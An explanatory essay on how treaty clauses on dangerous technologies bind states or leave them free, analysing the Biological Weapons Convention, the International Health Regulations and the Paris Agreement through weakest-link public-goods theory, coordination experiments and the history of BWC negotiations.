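# Permissive clauses and binding minimum standards in technology risk treaties

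## How treaty clauses bind states or leave them free

States use treaties on dangerous technologies to forbid certain acts, such as making a biological weapon, and to promise one another some degree of national preparedness, meaning the laws, institutions, skills and equipment with which a state prevents, detects and responds to a hazard. A ban allows none of the forbidden act, but preparedness has no natural level, so drafters must either set a required level for all states or let each state choose its own. Governments have faced this choice over disease, nuclear material, aviation and banking, and now face it over artificial intelligence.

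A treaty clause can encourage states to set up a national office that outsiders can contact, or it can require them to do so. Since 2023, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, have been negotiating ways to strengthen it. In the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which its chair submitted that October, states "are encouraged to enhance effectiveness of the national implementation" of the treaty, for instance by "establishing national contact points". The International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's rules on diseases that cross borders, are already law. They require every state to designate a focal point, and focal points "shall be accessible at all times".

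A government could adopt the first clause, appoint no focal point for twenty years and still comply. A government breaches the second clause if it appoints no focal point, or if its focal point fails to answer a call at three in the morning. The second clause does not itself prevent a government from staffing the office with one overworked official who has no laboratory to call.

The first clause is permissive. Such a clause encourages or invites a measure, or leaves its content to each state, so a state that does little does not breach the treaty. The second comes close to a binding minimum standard, which legally requires every party to reach a stated level that others can check.

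### Four kinds of instrument

The health clause has the stronger verb and is also in a stronger kind of document, two differences that are worth considering separately.

A treaty binds only the states that ratify it. They must perform it in good faith, even if their own law conflicts with it or their preferences change. By contrast, once the World Health Assembly adopts the International Health Regulations, they bind every member state that does not object by a deadline. Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments to the regulations, though seven of them only wanted time for their parliaments to approve the changes.

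A decision of the UN Security Council binds member states without their further consent, because they agree to carry out such decisions when they join the United Nations. The Council used that power in Resolution 1540, which the University of Bradford's *National Implementation* discusses alongside the Biological Weapons Convention. Under the resolution, states "shall take and enforce effective measures" against the spread of biological weapons.

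A political commitment creates no legal duty, however solemnly states sign it. The signatories of the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on European security, specified that the text was not eligible for registration with the UN as a treaty. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) point out in *The Concept of Legalization* that under such a text a state may protest and apply political pressure but cannot bring a legal claim. The BWC draft is also in this category, because if delegates adopt it, it goes to a conference of the parties as a set of recommendations. According to the secretariat's count in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), delegates had agreed, at least provisionally, on 93.5 per cent of a later revision by late August 2026. They had one five-day session left, in December.

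Political texts can have legal effect. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice held that decisions by a treaty's parties can create binding duties where the treaty provides for it. They can also settle what the treaty means if they express the parties' agreement in substance on the point. The Court relied on two decisions by the parties to name 1.5°C as the primary temperature goal of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. The Oxford lawyer Rajamani, in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations*, objects that both decisions reaffirmed the full range from "well below 2°C" to 1.5°C, so it is hard to see where the parties agreed to drop the upper end. A government that accepts a political text because it seems to create no legal duties runs some risk that a court will later decide otherwise.

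### Five questions to put to a clause

Whatever the document, five questions sort a preparedness clause:

1. What is the verb: "shall", "should" or "are encouraged to"?
2. What qualifier softens it?
3. Does the text state a level and a date?
4. Who judges whether a state complies?
5. What follows a failure?

"Shall" normally creates a duty, while "should" normally does not, even inside a binding treaty. Bodansky (2016) explains in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* that a legal instrument can contain provisions that oblige nobody, so each provision has to be read individually. The last issue negotiators settled at Paris was a "shall" left in the first sentence of Article 4.4, on developed countries' emission targets, which turned a provision they had intended as non-binding into an obligation. For the United States, the word decided whether the president could join without going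 to the Senate. According to *The last minute correction to Paris* (2015), changing it to "should" appeared to make "all the constitutional difference". The BWC draft's paragraph on national laws is weaker still. It provides that states "should be encouraged to strengthen, review, and update" them, which only recommends that somebody encourage states to act.

A qualifier is a phrase that softens the duty a verb creates. Abbott and colleagues give several examples. Parties to the UN climate convention must act on greenhouse gases, but only after considering "their specific national and regional development priorities, objectives, and circumstances". Members of the International Monetary Fund need only "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies. Some qualifiers scale the duty to a state's means, so that a poor country owes less than a rich one, but outsiders can still ask whether the country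 did what its means allowed. Others, such as "as appropriate", weaken the duty more because they let the state itself decide what to do, which leaves outsiders little basis for questioning its choice.

A treaty clause that gives states a direction becomes a minimum standard when it specifies a level and a deadline. The labour agreement attached to the North American Free Trade Agreement obliged its parties to "provide for high labor standards", and nobody can tell from those words whether a given factory law is good enough. The health regulations, by contrast, give each state five years to build the core public health capacities listed in an annex. A precise clause can still demand little, because drafters can easily write an exact minimum that every party already meets. In an example from Abbott and colleagues, drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour may slow down more for a sign reading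 "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55.

Domestic law is a misleading guide to who interprets vague treaty rules. A national court can define a loose phrase like "due care" case by case. Few treaties have such a court, so states mostly interpret vague rules for themselves, and no legislature above them can overturn a self-serving reading. Self-assessment, in which a state reports on its own compliance, leaves interpretation with the state. Evaluation by outside experts begins to change that, especially where the state cannot refuse the visit. Where judges do have power, even loosely worded rules can have real force. The founding treaty of the European Economic Community banned agreements that distort competition, in very general terms, and the European courts and Commission built a detailed body of law on that ban.

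If a treaty has no provision for breach, general international law applies by default, so the state in breach owes reparation and the states it has injured may take proportionate measures against it. This default works poorly for preparedness because generally only an injured state may complain, and a neighbour's lack of a required laboratory injures no one until an outbreak occurs. Koremenos (2014) uses the term "informalism" for the absence of a whole element, such as any provision for punishment, and distinguishes it from vague or non-binding wording. A treaty can define a duty precisely and still set no penalty for breaching it. Some international bodies have a stronger remedy because they can withhold something the state wants, such as a loan, technical help or the right to take part.

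The two clauses about contact offices come out as follows.

| Question | BWC draft, national contact points | Health regulations, focal points |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | "are encouraged to" | "shall" |
| Qualifier | None, and none needed | "in accordance with its national law and context", on how a state sets up the office |
| Level and date | Neither | Reachable at all times; states confirm contact details every year |
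| Who judges | Nobody | No body with power to rule, but WHO circulates the details, so a gap shows |
| What follows a failure | Nothing, since no state can fail | No stated penalty |

Even the binding clause is weak in its last two rows, but it sets a minimum standard clear enough that other governments can see for themselves whether a state has met it.

### Binding law without a minimum

A clause can use binding language and still set no minimum standard. Under the Paris Agreement, each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain successive nationally determined contributions", which are its own plans for cutting emissions. The duty to have a plan is legally binding, but each state chooses its own target, so on the plain wording a government that files a weak one has kept its promise. In *The 2015 Paris Agreement*, Rajamani described the treaty as a calibrated mix of hard, soft and non-obligations,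 which its drafters arrived at for political reasons. The Court's opinion has since narrowed states' choice of target. Rajamani judges that it strengthened the duties in content, language and precision, but that states' discretion still dominates oversight and review. The BWC's central duty on national law similarly requires states to take "any necessary measures" against biological weapons without specifying which measures are necessary.

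Lawyers also distinguish duties of conduct from duties of result. A duty of result obliges a state to achieve a particular outcome. A duty of conduct obliges it to make a proper effort or, in words the International Court of Justice repeated in 2025, to "employ all means reasonably available". Due diligence is the standard for judging that effort, and the Court said that what diligence requires varies with each state's capabilities. This is fair to poor states, but it means that a duty of conduct alone produces different standards in different countries, which a common minimum is meant to prevent. The Court left room for a general standard where the character of the risk calls for one, and it called that standard stringent for the climate.

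The European Union has claimed that the BWC's duty on national measures is a duty of result, but that label would not by itself make the duty more demanding. The Court held that neither duties of conduct nor duties of result are automatically more onerous, and that some duties have features of both. Preparedness can involve both types. No government can guarantee that an epidemic will never start on its soil, so a duty to prevent one can only be a duty to try. But a treaty can require a country to have a working reference laboratory by a given date, and an inspector can quickly check whether it does. A binding minimum standard is in this sense a duty of result about means. It requires a state to have certain abilities but does not guarantee that they will be sufficient in an emergency.

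### Hard law and soft law

The five questions are based on a scheme that Abbott and colleagues devised to measure how far states have turned a commitment into law. The scheme has three dimensions. *Obligation* is how far a rule legally binds a state, so that the state's conduct is subject to scrutiny under the rules and procedures of international law. *Precision* is how unambiguously the rule defines what a state must do. *Delegation* is how much authority states have given third parties to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. The verb and the qualifier mainly determine obligation, the level and the date determine precision, and the last two questions are about delegation.

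Hard law scores high on all three dimensions (obligation, precision and delegation), or at least on obligation and delegation. Soft law covers the many weaker combinations. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is binding and precise but delegates little. The Helsinki Final Act is fairly precise but not legally binding. Because the three dimensions vary independently, a clause can be soft in several ways, and a drafter who wants to strengthen it needs to know where it is weak.

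The scheme deliberately omits how much a rule demands and whether states comply with it. A hard rule may therefore require very little of a state. The scheme's inventors left out compliance because they wanted to keep open the question of whether legal form changes behaviour. *The last minute correction to Paris* quotes Bodansky, who thought this question next to impossible to answer empirically.

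### Why states want permissive wording

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two of the five scholars who devised the scheme, argue that vague clauses are usually a deliberate choice by states, given the politics at home and abroad, rather than a result of poor drafting.

Sovereignty is the most familiar reason states want permissive clauses. Eleven governments rejected the 2024 health amendments, and four of them, including the United States and Italy, appear to have done so mostly because they saw the rules as interfering with their sovereignty. Differences in legal systems and resources matter as much. CBW Events' *National implementation at WG6* (2025) notes that BWC parties have long recognized that no single arrangement fits all of them. Some cannot find parliamentary time to pass a law, and others pass one but lack the money to enforce it. A uniform duty would put such states in breach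 from the start or keep them from joining.

Secrecy affects verification more than the standard itself. A government may be willing to secure its laboratories but not to show foreigners how it does so. Under the BWC Working Group draft, any future investigation of an alleged breach would have to balance effective verification against the protection of national security information and confidential proprietary rights.

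Permissive clauses are also quicker to agree. The BWC Working Group decides by consensus, so one delegation can hold up any sentence, and the wording that gets through is wording that encourages states to act. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that on one day in February 2026, delegates agreed a paragraph encouraging states to run awareness and education activities but reached no conclusion on changes to the yearly declarations about biological facilities.

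States can have good reasons to avoid binding terms. Bodansky warns in *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* that binding form can be a "double-edged sword" if it leads states to stay away or promise less. States can also strengthen weak terms later. Their 1985 convention on the ozone layer was legally binding but mostly encouraged action rather than requiring it, and two years later they added the exact limits of the Montreal Protocol. The draft by the chair of the BWC talks leaves room for a similar sequence by proposing a further working group on compliance and verification, which would consider legally binding measures among other options.

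## When safety depends on the least prepared state

Whether a common minimum standard justifies slower negotiations and fewer participating states depends on how the efforts of different states combine. Greenhouse gases from every country mix in one atmosphere, so a country that ignores its emissions makes the total cut smaller but doesn't undo the other countries' cuts. With smallpox, by contrast, travellers could carry the virus from any country where it still circulated to any other, so every country had to keep vaccinating.

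The economist Jack Hirshleifer drew this distinction in 1983 and restated the smallpox type of case in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985). Here x₁, x₂ and so on stand for each state's effort, and X stands for the protection they all share.

| How efforts combine | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Cutting greenhouse gases |
| Smallest effort (weakest-link problem) | X = min(x₁, …, xₙ) | Eradicating smallpox |
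| Largest effort (best-shot problem) | X = max(x₁, …, xₙ) | Inventing a vaccine that everyone may then use |

A permissive clause does little harm to the search for a vaccine, since one good laboratory is enough. In a climate treaty, it loses the emissions cuts that the idle states would have made. In an eradication campaign, it allows any single state to make the effort fail for everyone by not acting.

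Where only the smallest effort counts, any effort beyond it is wasted. To illustrate Hirshleifer's two-party diagram with numbers, suppose A would pay for at most 4 units of protection and B for up to 7. B gains nothing from building more than 4 unless A does too, so B stops at 4. The best level for the two together is between 4 and 7. A will not raise its protection to that level at its own expense, but B would gain enough to pay A to do so.

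Few hazards depend entirely on the least prepared state. A country with good hospitals does better in an epidemic than a country without them, wherever the outbreak began. For such cases, Hirshleifer ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight, with the heaviest on the smallest contribution: X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. The formula gives the plain sum if every weight is 1, and the strict weakest link if the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0.

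If three states make efforts of 2, 6 and 10, weighted 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their shared protection is 4. One more unit of effort adds 0.6 if it comes from the weakest state and 0.1 if it comes from the strongest. The strongest state therefore still has some reason to improve, but the same effort by the weakest adds six times as much protection. Economists call this kind of shared protection a weaker-link good. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that states can design self-enforcing institutions for such goods that leave members better off than if they acted separately.

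The theory also assumes that no member can protect itself alone. Hirshleifer's example was an island called Anarchia, where each resident builds the dyke along his own stretch of coast and the sea comes in over the lowest one. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, points out that a resident can build a dyke all the way round his own land, including the inland side. On a square island with two owners, he needs three lengths of dyke instead of two, but he no longer depends on his neighbour's. States do something similar with quarantines and import bans. How much the weakest state limits the others' safety therefore depends on how much they must give up to shut it out.

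### Twenty states and one weak one

Serious accidents are partly a matter of chance, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how a group's risk depends on each of its members. Suppose that a serious failure in any of twenty states harms all of them, and that failures in different states are independent. If each state has a 99 per cent chance of getting through a year without one, the chance that all twenty do so is 0.99 to the power of twenty, or about 82 per cent.

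| The weak state | The other nineteen | Chance that all twenty succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 0.82 |
| 80% | 99% | 0.66 |
| 80% | 99.9% | 0.78 |
| 80% | 100% | 0.80 |

If nineteen states cut their failure rates tenfold, they would still achieve less than the weak state would by reaching the ordinary level, because its failure rate of 20 per cent is slightly larger than the other nineteen rates added together. Even if the nineteen never failed, the figure could not rise above 0.80. The weak state has to cut its failures twentyfold to catch up, but it can copy what the others already do, while nobody in the example has yet worked out how to reach 99.9 per cent.

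The result also depends on the size of the group. If each of 190 states has a 99 per cent chance of getting through the year without a failure, the chance that all of them do is only 0.15. One laggard at 80 per cent lowers it to 0.12. Most of the risk then comes from ordinary failures in the other 189 states, so the group needs a higher common standard more than it needs to help the laggard.

### Why careful states stop being careful

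The calculation holds the other states' effort fixed. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) examines what happens when careful parties can react to careless ones. Its example is an airline deciding whether to screen checked bags. The airline also carries bags transferred from other airlines, which its own screening does not cover. In 1988 a bomb in a transferred bag destroyed Pan Am flight 103.

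In their numerical example, an airline that does not screen has a 10 per cent chance of accepting a bomb from its own passengers. Any airline has a 20 per cent chance of receiving one from a partner that does not screen. An explosion costs 1,000 and screening costs 95. Each airline's expected cost is as follows:

| | Partner screens | Partner does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| Airline screens | 95 | 295 |
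| Airline does not screen | 100 | 280 |

If the partner screens, screening saves the airline 5. If the partner does not, screening leaves the airline 15 worse off, because a bomb may arrive from the partner anyway and a second explosion would add nothing to the loss. So either both airlines screen or neither does, and if neither does, each bears an expected cost of 280 instead of the 95 it would bear if both screened. Brookings' *Interdependent Security* applies the same reasoning to computer networks, where strict precautions on one machine may help little once a hacker has come in through another.

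The trap exists only when screening costs between 80 and 100. Below that range, each airline would screen whatever its partner did, and above it, neither would. Within the range, an airline needs only the assurance that its partner will screen, which a binding minimum standard can provide. In a larger group, once enough airlines screen, it becomes worthwhile for the rest to do the same. Kunreuther and Heal doubt that insurance and legal liability will persuade enough airlines to screen, and suggest regulation, taxes or an industry association instead.

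### The minimum-effort experiments

Theory does not settle whether a group with both a good and a bad stable outcome will reach the good one. One reason for optimism is that nobody in a weakest-link problem gains by leaving the work to others. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed in the laboratory that people free-ride least when the smallest contribution determines the result for everyone, and most when the largest does. Subjects in that experiment moved in turn. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reported a much bleaker result when subjects chose at the same time without talking.

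In each round, 14 to 16 students each picked an effort level from 1 to 7. A student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own effort. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone picked 7 and 70 cents if everyone picked 1. A student who picked 7 while somebody else picked 1 earned 10 cents.

After each round the experimenters announced the lowest effort. Crawford (1991) reports in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* that 72 per cent of the students dropped to an effort of 1 within ten rounds. The students understood the game. When the experimenters made effort free, 96 per cent chose 7 by the fifth round, and when they restored the cost, 84 per cent dropped to 1 within five rounds.

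Pairs did far better. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collected fifth-round results from several experiments of this kind. Every member chose 7 in 86 per cent of pairs, 18 per cent of groups of three, and no group of six or more. In every group of eight or more, at least one member chose 1.

Much of this follows from arithmetic. If the other players will choose either 1 or 7, a student can expect to earn as much from choosing 7 as from choosing 1 when there is a 50 per cent chance that all of them choose 7. That requires 50 per cent confidence in a single partner, but about 95 per cent confidence in each of fifteen others.

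Groups that fall to low effort can recover. In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper (2006) put students into "firms" of four for thirty rounds. Each student chose how many hours to work hard, from 0 to 40 in steps of ten, and earned a bonus based on the lowest number chosen in the firm. The bonus was very low at first. A worker who moved from 0 to 10 hours lost 50 pesetas, the experiment's currency, if anyone else stayed at 0, and gained only 10 if all the others followed. By the tenth round, the lowest effort was zero in 45 of 58 firms, according to the 2004 working paper, which gives the full results.

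The experimenters then raised the bonus in 48 firms, and 33 had a higher minimum effort ten rounds later. Large increases worked no better than small ones. Brandts and Cooper infer that the bonus worked mainly as a signal for everyone to move at once. When they later cut the bonus back to its original rate, average effort fell sharply but stayed above where it had started. If governments behave at all similarly, setting a date on which every state must raise its standard may matter as much as the money offered for doing so.

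The workers could also see how much effort each member of their firm had made, which seems to have helped. Firms were much less likely to recover in a related experiment that showed workers only the lowest figure. But publishing every choice made little difference in van Huyck and colleagues' large groups, so transparency does not always help. In a follow-up, *It's What You Say Not What You Pay* (2005), Brandts and Cooper let managers talk to the workers as well as pay them, and talking was more effective than paying.

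Weber tried to prevent the collapse. He started with pairs, who cooperate easily, and added students slowly, mostly one at a time, until there were twelve. In nine sessions the newcomers knew the results of all the earlier rounds. Three of those groups reached twelve members with everyone still choosing 7, and two more kept the lowest effort at 3 or above for at least two rounds at full size. The lowest effort fell to 1 in the other four, as it did in all five groups that had begun with twelve. In three further sessions the newcomers did not know the earlier results, and the lowest effort in every group had fallen to 1 by the time it had eight members.

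When Weber let students manage group growth, all four managers expanded too fast, but two started over more slowly and ended with large groups at efforts of 6 and 7. Large groups can also form without experimenters controlling their growth. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017), groups could merge and members could leave, and in most communities large high-effort groups formed around small founding ones. These results support starting a treaty with a few states at a high standard and admitting others that can see the group's record.

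The analogy is weakest here because Weber's waiting students could not lower the minimum of the pair already playing, whereas a state outside a health treaty can still be the source of an epidemic. A small group of careful states is therefore safe only if it can isolate itself from the others or bring them into the treaty before something goes wrong.

Governments differ from the students in other ways, some of which may make coordination easier and others harder. Diplomats can talk, and most of these students could not, although Weber notes that large groups struggle even when they can communicate. Governments are also organizations, and *Efficiency Gains from Team-Based Coordination* reports better results from teams than from individuals. But the students learned the group's minimum after every round, while a government may not discover which neighbour is weakest until that neighbour fails.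 There are also far more states than there were players. In a game about bank runs, *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment* found that when the better choice is risky enough, results from groups of ten do not predict how larger groups behave.

The experiments are good evidence that mistrust alone can bring a group down to a level that all its members dislike. They do not show how often this happens to states, and the record of actual treaties is a better source for that.

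### States that will not and states that cannot

Every student in these experiments could choose 7, but some governments could not reach a high standard of preparedness even if they tried, because they lack money, trained staff or control of their own territory. Brandts and Cooper observe that the worst performer in an organization may lack either skill or effort. The shared result is equally bad either way, but the remedies differ.

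A state that holds back only because it doubts that others will comply needs assurance, which a binding minimum standard, a common deadline and published results can provide. Assurance will not persuade a state that values the protection less than it costs, so the others must pay it to comply or penalize neglect, for instance by withholding something it wants. A state that is willing but unable needs equipment, training and time. Penalties will not help it, and a fine or a trade restriction may take away the money it needs to comply.

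Some states could not eradicate smallpox without outside help. According to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*, international donors gave $98 million, and countries where smallpox was endemic spent $200 million. The United States, the largest donor, recovers its contribution every 26 days because it no longer has to pay for smallpox vaccination and health care. The campaign still had trouble raising money because each rich country could hope that another would pay. A weakest-link problem can therefore include a free-rider problem over who helps the weakest states.

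No world government can compel states to join a treaty, so a treaty has to give each state a reason to join and comply. In *Why cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett sorts this problem by type of good. One state or a few can supply what he calls "single best efforts" without waiting for the rest, whereas weakest links "depend on the states that contribute the least". Barrett treats mutual restraint, in which states agree on what not to do, separately from common standards, in which they agree on what they ought to do. He also devotes a separate chapter to who pays.

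This distinction affects how a treaty should be drafted. When states promise restraint, each may be tempted to cheat while the others comply, so the treaty needs to deter cheating. Under a weakest-link standard, a state that values the result has no such temptation once it trusts the others to comply, so deterrence matters less and assurance and capacity matter more. *Global Public Goods*, a volume linked to the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, devotes a chapter to strengthening developing countries' capacity to take part.

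Governments do not always admit whether they are unwilling or unable to comply. An unwilling state can claim it lacks the means, and a poor one may hide its weakness for fear of losing trade or prestige. Self-assessment allows both. An offer of help, tied to external evaluation, can begin to distinguish them. If a state refuses free help, or accepts money and training but its laboratories still do not work several years later, lack of means becomes a less convincing excuse.

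## The Biological Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons absolutely but only loosely defines what each government must do to prevent them. Under Article I, its 189 parties may never develop, produce, acquire or keep biological weapons. Under Article IV, every party "shall" take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the same acts on its territory and anywhere else under its control.

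The qualifier "in accordance with its constitutional processes" is mild, since it only lets each country make law in its usual way. The latitude comes from the word "necessary", which the convention has no court to apply as an objective test. UNODA's *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention* says that the necessary measures "depend on the circumstances and legal systems of each State Party". Article IV, in force since 1975, sets no deadline and does not mention criminal penalties, laboratory licences or the security of pathogen collections.

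The convention has no inspectors to judge whether a party has done enough. Parties may consult one another about a problem, and any of them may complain to the UN Security Council, whose five permanent members can each veto an investigation. In 2022 Russia became the first party to lodge such a complaint, alleging weapons work at laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it. A government seems very unlikely to go to the Security Council merely because its neighbour has no licensing system for laboratories, and the convention sets no penalty for lacking one.

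Article IV sets a weak minimum standard, since a state with no relevant law would struggle to argue that none was necessary. But a government that passes a one-line criminal prohibition and never inspects a laboratory can argue that it has complied. The clause requires states to act but lets them decide how much to do, so in practice it is permissive.

The parties have tried to fill the gap at review conferences, held about every five years. These conferences have called on states to pass criminal laws and secure dangerous pathogens, and in 2006 one decided that each state "should designate" a national contact point. None of these measures is legally binding. *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) provides some evidence of how states respond to such requests. It covers the record of the 19 parties in the Middle East, compiled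 by the convention's four-person secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit.

| Request to parties | Middle Eastern parties that met it |
|---|---|
| Name a national contact point | 18 |
| Send a yearly declaration at least once since 1987 | 17 |
| Send one in at least three of the past five years | 13 |
| Report on cooperation under Article X at the 2022 conference | 3 |
| Report on compliance at the 2022 conference | 2 |
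| Report on assistance under Article VII at the 2022 conference | 1 |

Comoros, one of the 19, joined only in 2025 and could not have reported in 2022, but this barely affects the result. Nearly every government named an official, which takes almost no effort, but very few wrote an account of their own compliance. One region is a small sample, but it suggests that permissive requests work quite well for easy measures and badly for those that take staff time or invite awkward questions.

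### Help during an attack and help beforehand

Article VII of the convention requires parties to assist a state that a breach has exposed to danger. The duty begins only when the Security Council decides that such a danger exists, so a veto can block it. The article also does not require parties to keep vaccines, mobile laboratories or trained teams in reserve, so a victim would get whatever other governments happened to have and chose to send. No state invoked the article in the convention's first fifty years.

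The BWC Working Group draft of October 2025 would add a register of equipment and teams that states could deploy, but all offers would be "voluntary in nature", and the states making them would pay. The draft also recommends voluntary guidelines on what a government should tell the Security Council when asking for help. Its most useful point on preparedness is that better disease surveillance helps against both natural and deliberate outbreaks. The draft therefore says that states "should strengthen capacity-building".

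Article X matters more to a country that lacks a working laboratory. It gives every party the right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Parties "in a position to do so" must also cooperate in using biology to prevent disease. The preprint *BWC Article X* (2025) points out that both the scope of the article and the standard for complying with it remain open to each party's interpretation.

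Governments have also disagreed for decades about what the article is for. Some importing countries want a way to challenge refusals of export licences, while exporting countries want to keep the right to refuse exports that might contribute to a weapon. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) calls this probably the hardest issue left in the current talks.

The funding terms have weakened along with the wording. The draft would create a cooperation programme under Article X, supported by a fund. In August 2026 India reminded delegates that the fund was originally to come from assessed contributions, a fixed share from every party, but had become voluntary in the search for consensus. The Netherlands wanted the European Union, which is not a party, to be able to contribute, and warned that the Netherlands was unlikely to contribute on its own otherwise. The United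 States objected to accepting money from non-parties. States that want to build up their laboratories but cannot do so alone therefore still depend on voluntary contributions.

Delegates in these negotiations take even the choice of auxiliary verb seriously. The United Nations transcript of that session's last meeting records a dispute over an advisory group whose only task would be to produce a factual report on cooperation. The draft had said that the group "may" report, and a new version changed this to "should". The United States objected to the change, Iran wanted "will", and France asked to keep all three options open.

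### The protocol that failed in 2001

The parties once came close to replacing much of this discretion with fixed duties. An Ad Hoc Group open to all parties began negotiating a legally binding protocol in 1995, and in spring 2001 its Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, produced a compromise text of about 200 pages.

The protocol would have obliged states to declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories, their vaccine plants and certain other facilities that worked with dangerous pathogens. A new international organization would have visited randomly chosen declared sites and could have investigated suspected breaches. Each party would also have had to pass criminal laws and set up a national authority to work with the organization.

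Even so, this was mainly a transparency scheme. A random visit would have tested whether a declaration was accurate, so a badly run laboratory could have passed if its declaration was honest. The protocol would have set states a firm minimum for criminal law and reporting, but not for the skills and equipment that preparedness also requires.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and the whole approach behind it. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch a state determined to cheat and would expose both biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The first objection is a strong one. The same fermenter can produce a vaccine or a weapon, a military programme can be small, and staff can clean a site before inspectors arrive, so an inspection that finds nothing is weak evidence of compliance.

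Supporters of the protocol could accept imperfect inspections because compulsory declarations force a cheating state to lie in writing, which leaves discrepancies for others to find. In 1995, UN inspectors in Iraq noticed that the government could not account for tonnes of imported material for growing bacteria, and Iraq then admitted that it had run a biological weapons programme. However, those inspectors had far wider powers than the protocol would have granted, because Iraq had lost a war. It is impossible to know whether the protocol's weaker system would have caught anyone.

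At the review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the conference suspended its work for a year. Without the rule of consensus, the group could have continued, as a number of delegates wanted (CBW Events, 2025), but a majority could not have made the United States join. A protocol without the United States would have left out the world's largest biodefence programme and much of the global biotechnology industry. The United States, which blocked the common standard, was also among the best-prepared states, so money and training would not have removed the obstacle in this case.

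### What states declare each year

The protocol's failure left the convention with confidence-building measures (CBMs), the yearly declarations that parties had agreed on in 1986. In them, governments describe their high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. Their commitment to do so is only political. The deadline is 15 April, but the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit* says governments may file at any time if they have to.

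According to Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, fewer than half of the parties reported in any year until 2021. CBW Events (2025) counts 106 returns in 2023, the first total above a hundred, and 113 in 2024, from about 60 per cent of the parties. By 12 September 2025 the BWC Implementation Support Unit already had 108 returns for that year and expected a new record.

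Daniel Feakes, who heads the unit, gave delegates a fuller picture in August 2025, according to a United Nations (2025) transcript.

| | 2020 | By mid-August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns received by the 15 April deadline | 39 | 67 |
| States submitting for the first time that year | 1 | 9 |
| Parties that had never submitted | 62 | 35 |

Only 63 parties, a third of the total, had reported in every one of the previous six years. Still, reporting has clearly improved under a request that nobody can enforce, and defenders of permissive clauses can fairly cite this. Since 2022 the unit has run 55 training events on the declarations for people from 145 parties, and in 2024 it opened a simpler website for submitting them. Training cannot explain the whole increase, because returns had been rising since 2017. But a run of first-time submissions is what one would expect if many governments that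 had never reported lacked know-how and had no objection to reporting.

Many contact points say they have no legal power to demand information from other ministries or from laboratories. A state that has done little under Article IV therefore also has trouble producing a good declaration, because its officials cannot find out what they are supposed to declare. Training helps officials fill in the form but does not give them this legal power.

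Nobody checks whether the returns are accurate. The form on national laws consists largely of yes-or-no boxes, so a government with one old statute can give the same answer as a government with a full system of licences and inspections. Feakes reminded delegates that parties did not design CBMs to assess compliance. When Shearer and colleagues interviewed 53 people about how to improve the system, they started from familiar weaknesses, including a shortage of analysis and doubts about whether returns are complete and accurate.

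Even the governments that receive the declarations do little to analyse them. About 65 per cent of the 2025 declarations were open only to other parties, so outside researchers could not study them. At a workshop for contact points in Geneva in late 2024, the secretariat asked participants whether they read other countries' declarations. Of the roughly 60 respondents, 29 per cent never did, 30 per cent hardly ever did and 7 per cent, or about four people, did so regularly. Those who attended were presumably more interested than the average contact point. Article IV does not appoint anyone to judge compliance. Other governments could in principle do so, but they would first have to read the declarations.

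Of those polled, 77 per cent saw value in discussing the returns together. Such discussion would be a modest step towards outside evaluation and give a government some reason to expect questions about a careless return.

### The talks of 2023 to 2026

The current Working Group is the parties' most serious attempt to strengthen the convention since the protocol. Its October 2025 draft has five short paragraphs on national implementation, and three of them contain only encouragement. Besides updating their laws, states "should be encouraged" to develop voluntary codes of conduct and to submit their declarations consistently and on time. Another paragraph recommends encouraging states to encourage laboratories to "uphold the highest possible biosafety and biosecurity standards", which would not oblige states to impose those standards or laboratories to meet them.

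The annex that holds these recommendations uses "must" once, to require that invoices for the convention's budget carry a due date.

Parts of the draft would still make a practical difference. The secretariat would grow from four people to seven and get resources to help states write laws on request. Governments that find the yearly declaration too hard could submit partial ones as a first step. The parties would also begin reviewing the declaration forms, which they last revised substantially in 1991. The record of the CBMs gives some reason to expect these measures to help governments that are unable to act, but they would do nothing about governments that are able to act and prefer not to.

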